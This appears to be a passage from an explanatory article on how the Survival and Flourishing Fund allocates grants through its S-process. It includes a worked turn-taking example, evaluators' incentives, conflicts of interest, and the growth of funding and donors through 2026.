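SFF chooses grants by the S-process, short for "Simulation Process", which turns several evaluators' stated valuations of applicants into recommended amounts. The earliest round known to have used it was in the fourth quarter of 2019, which is also the first round listed on SFF's page of past rounds, *SFF Grant & Application Announcements*. SFF may also have used it for the third-quarter grants of 2019, since its homepage lists them and attributes every listed grant either to the S-process or to the Initiative Committee, which SFF created only in 2024. However, SFF does not seem to have described how it chose the third-quarter grants.

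Each evaluator, whom SFF calls a "Recommender", first estimates how much good an extra dollar would do at each applicant. This estimate normally falls as the applicant receives more, because the most useful spending comes first. An algorithm then lets the evaluators take turns allocating money, each giving it to the applicant where they think it would do the most good at that point (Survival and Flourishing Fund, 2023).

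Suppose a donor has $60,000 and two evaluators, Ana and Ben, who take turns allocating $10,000. A laboratory, a school and an archive have applied. Ana and Ben give these scores to the first, second and third $10,000 that each applicant might receive:

| Applicant | Ana's scores | Ben's scores |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory | 10, 8, 3 | 8, 7, 2 |
| School | 6, 4, 2 | 1, 0, 0 |
| Archive | 0, 0, 0 | 9, 6, 4 |

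Ana goes first and gives $10,000 to the laboratory, which she scores at 10. Ben scores a second $10,000 for the laboratory at 7 and a first $10,000 for the archive at 9, so he funds the archive. Ana then gives the laboratory its second $10,000, which she scores at 8, and Ben gives the archive its second, which he scores at 6. Ana scores a third $10,000 for the laboratory at only 3, so she funds the school, which she scores at 6. Ben gives the last $10,000 to the archive. The archive ends up with $30,000, the laboratory with $20,000 and the school with $10,000.

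The archive receives the most even though Ana thinks it is worthless. If the donor had averaged the two sets of scores and funded the highest averages, the laboratory would have received $30,000 and the archive $20,000. SFF deliberately designed the S-process to favour applicants that excite at least one evaluator over those that everybody finds acceptable.

This calculation is provisional. The evaluators vote on which disagreements to discuss, talk them through, and revise their scores, and then the algorithm runs again with the new numbers. Donors also state how much they value deferring to each evaluator, and different donors can weigh the evaluators differently. In the example, a donor who trusted Ana more could let her allocate $40,000 and Ben $20,000. Donors can still change the amounts at the end.

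Turn-taking, at least in this simplified form, can reward evaluators for misrepresenting their views. If Ana pretended to see no value in the laboratory, she would spend all three of her turns on the school. Ben would fund the archive once and then, seeing that nobody else was interested in the laboratory, give it $20,000. The laboratory would get the same grant as before, and the school would get $20,000 more. By Ana's real scores, that outcome is worth 30 instead of 24. Discussion makes this harder, because Ana would have to defend scores she did not believe to people who may know her views, but turn-taking still relies on evaluators being candid.

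### From one adviser to many

The most obvious change from BERI was who judged the applicants. According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2019-Q4 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2019), six people evaluated that round. SFF named five of them, including Critch and Oliver Habryka, who led the LessWrong team. The sixth remained anonymous.

Charities could also apply to SFF themselves. SFF invited applications in September 2019, and *Survival and Flourishing Fund grant applications open until October 4th* stated that individuals could apply only if an established charity sponsored them. BERI, by contrast, had invited individuals to compete for grants but does not seem to have invited applications from charities.

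| | BERI's grants to charities, 2017–2019 | SFF |
|---|---|---|
| Applications | No public call known | Open call for each round |
| Evaluators | Number not published; Critch was central | Six in late 2019; twelve planned for the 2026 main round |
| Funders | Tallinn | Tallinn and SFF's own fund in late 2019; Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz in 2026 |
| Published results | Separate announcements covering some grants | Lists giving funder, recipient, amount and purpose |
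| Who holds the money | BERI | Donors, or charities that host donor-advised funds |

Tallinn no longer had to pass his money through an intermediary's accounts. In the last quarter of 2019, he funded $1.09 million of grants directly, on top of the $920,000 from SFF's fund. His direct grants were more than half of the round, and none of that money would have counted against BERI in the public-support test.

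SFF's results are much easier to follow than BERI's, but its 2019 lists could omit grants by design. Any evaluator could veto the group's endorsement of a grant, which kept it out of the published S-process results but didn't stop a donor from making it. SFF promised to disclose all grants from its own fund on its homepage anyway, but made no such promise for Tallinn's. By the second half of 2023, SFF had a better system that let evaluators mark grants they disagreed with on the public list, though none did so in that round.

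A larger group of evaluators also did not remove the conflicts of interest that came with working in a small field. CFAR received $200,000 from SFF and Tallinn in a round that Critch and Habryka both helped to evaluate. Critch had co-founded CFAR, and it was the legal home of Habryka's project. SFF's list for the first half of 2021 includes $898,000 from Tallinn for Critch's own research at CHAI. Unlike at BERI, several other people had judged the applicants, and the grants are publicly listed.

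Some of the groups that BERI had considered got a funding decision under the new system. Leverage Research, one of the three on which Critch had asked the public for testimonials, received $80,000 from Tallinn in the first half of 2020. Griffes, who had passed on the news of the handover, received $30,000 in the same round towards a master's degree in mental health, with Johns Hopkins University as the receiving charity. The rule against funding individuals therefore still allowed a grant to support one person, as long as a charity received the money.

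Tallinn could still ignore the evaluators. In 2023, before the round was over, he gave $1 million to a group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology led by Max Tegmark, his co-founder at FLI. The S-process recommended $223,000. SFF openly says that donors may use what they learn from a round to make grants it did not endorse.

### Complaints from an evaluator

Habryka evaluated applications again in late 2020, and his team at Lightcone Infrastructure helped develop the software. In 2026 the team launched its own platform for donors, Lightcone Commons, where it calls the usual way of applying for grants "a terrible experience". Applications typically take more than six months, and people often have to rewrite them for dozens of funders. Applicants also have good reason to oversell themselves, which can turn an evaluation into a contest.

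Lightcone's complaint about delay applies to the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), although Lightcone does not direct any of these complaints at SFF by name. SFF estimates in its 2026 rules that a round takes six to eight months. Speculation Grants partly remedy this. Trusted people chosen by Tallinn or an SFF adviser can award them at any time of year, and most organisations receive the money within a month of approval.

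A Speculation Grant also guarantees an applicant a place in the next full round. More than 95 per cent of the applications that evaluators considered in past rounds had a Speculation Grant, so the people who award these grants do most of the initial screening. Evaluators can admit other applicants but rarely do. The screening helps evaluators, who have limited time and are required by SFF only to skim each eligible application. But an applicant who is unlucky in the screening may never reach the larger and more varied group of evaluators.

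The *ai safety funder bulletin* describes Lightcone's platform as using the same S-process, but with less work for applicants and evaluators and four rounds a year. Evaluators can recommend any organisation, whether or not it has applied. They receive 2 per cent of the money donors entrust to them, whereas in 2019 SFF described its evaluators as volunteers.

Lightcone also wants to reduce the temptation to hold back and let someone else pay. When two donors want to support the same project, they split the cost in proportion to how much each is giving in that round. This rule addresses the temptation more directly for donors than for evaluators like Ana, and Lightcone calls it imperfect. Lightcone also has a financial interest in the comparison, because it charges donors 3 per cent of each grant for using the platform.

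### The division of labour in 2026

SFF's grantmaking grew slowly at first, from $2.01 million in the last quarter of 2019 to $3.63 million in the second half of 2020. Each of its two rounds in 2021 distributed nearly $10 million. According to *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025), the 2025 round was worth $34.92 million. SFF expects to distribute $63.64 million from the 2026 main round, about 32 times what BERI and its grantees announced over the entire earlier program.

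Much of the latest increase comes from Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and the main donor behind Open Philanthropy. The grants SFF lists from him add up to about $29 million. The other grants total roughly $35 million, close to the total for 2025, when Tallinn was the only funder. When SFF invited applications, it had named only Tallinn as a funder and estimated that the main round would distribute between $14 million and $28 million.

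McCaleb took part as a donor in 2020 and 2021, and FLI, once a recipient of BERI's grants, helped fund the second round of 2023. Tallinn was the sole funder in 2024 and 2025, so the S-process had not by itself ended its recipients' dependence on him. Since 2025 SFF has also offered matching pledges, which it pays only if an organisation raises money elsewhere.

The evaluators have changed too. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) names six of that year's twelve evaluators, including the writer Scott Alexander. The *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) names nine of twelve, including Nate Soares and Malo Bourgon of MIRI. Neither announcement names Critch as an evaluator.

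A separate company, Survival and Flourishing Corp, builds the software that replaced the original spreadsheet. It also handles some payments, including those of the Initiative Committee, which makes grants without waiting for applications. Donors supply the money, evaluators recommend how to divide it, and the company runs the system, whereas at BERI, Critch and a small staff did almost everything except supply the money.

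BERI went back to helping researchers. Sawyer Bernath has run it since 2020, with Critch as its volunteer president. It now applies for Tallinn's money as other organizations do. He gave it $247,000 for general support in the second half of 2020, and further grants in 2021 for its work with CHAI and groups at Oxford, Cambridge and Stanford. By July 2022, it had received more than $1.6 million from SFF.

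In the 2026 main round, SFF recommended $549,000 for BERI itself. BERI is also the receiving charity for six other projects, which are due to receive about $2.47 million in total, plus up to $786,000 in matching pledges. The largest is the Oxford China Policy Lab, at nearly $1.4 million before matching. BERI is again receiving Tallinn's money for other people's work, but SFF's evaluators and donors now choose the projects.

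CFAR, the largest recipient of BERI's announced grants, is to get $5,000 from the 2026 main round, while Lightcone, which BERI also funded, is to get about $3.2 million.
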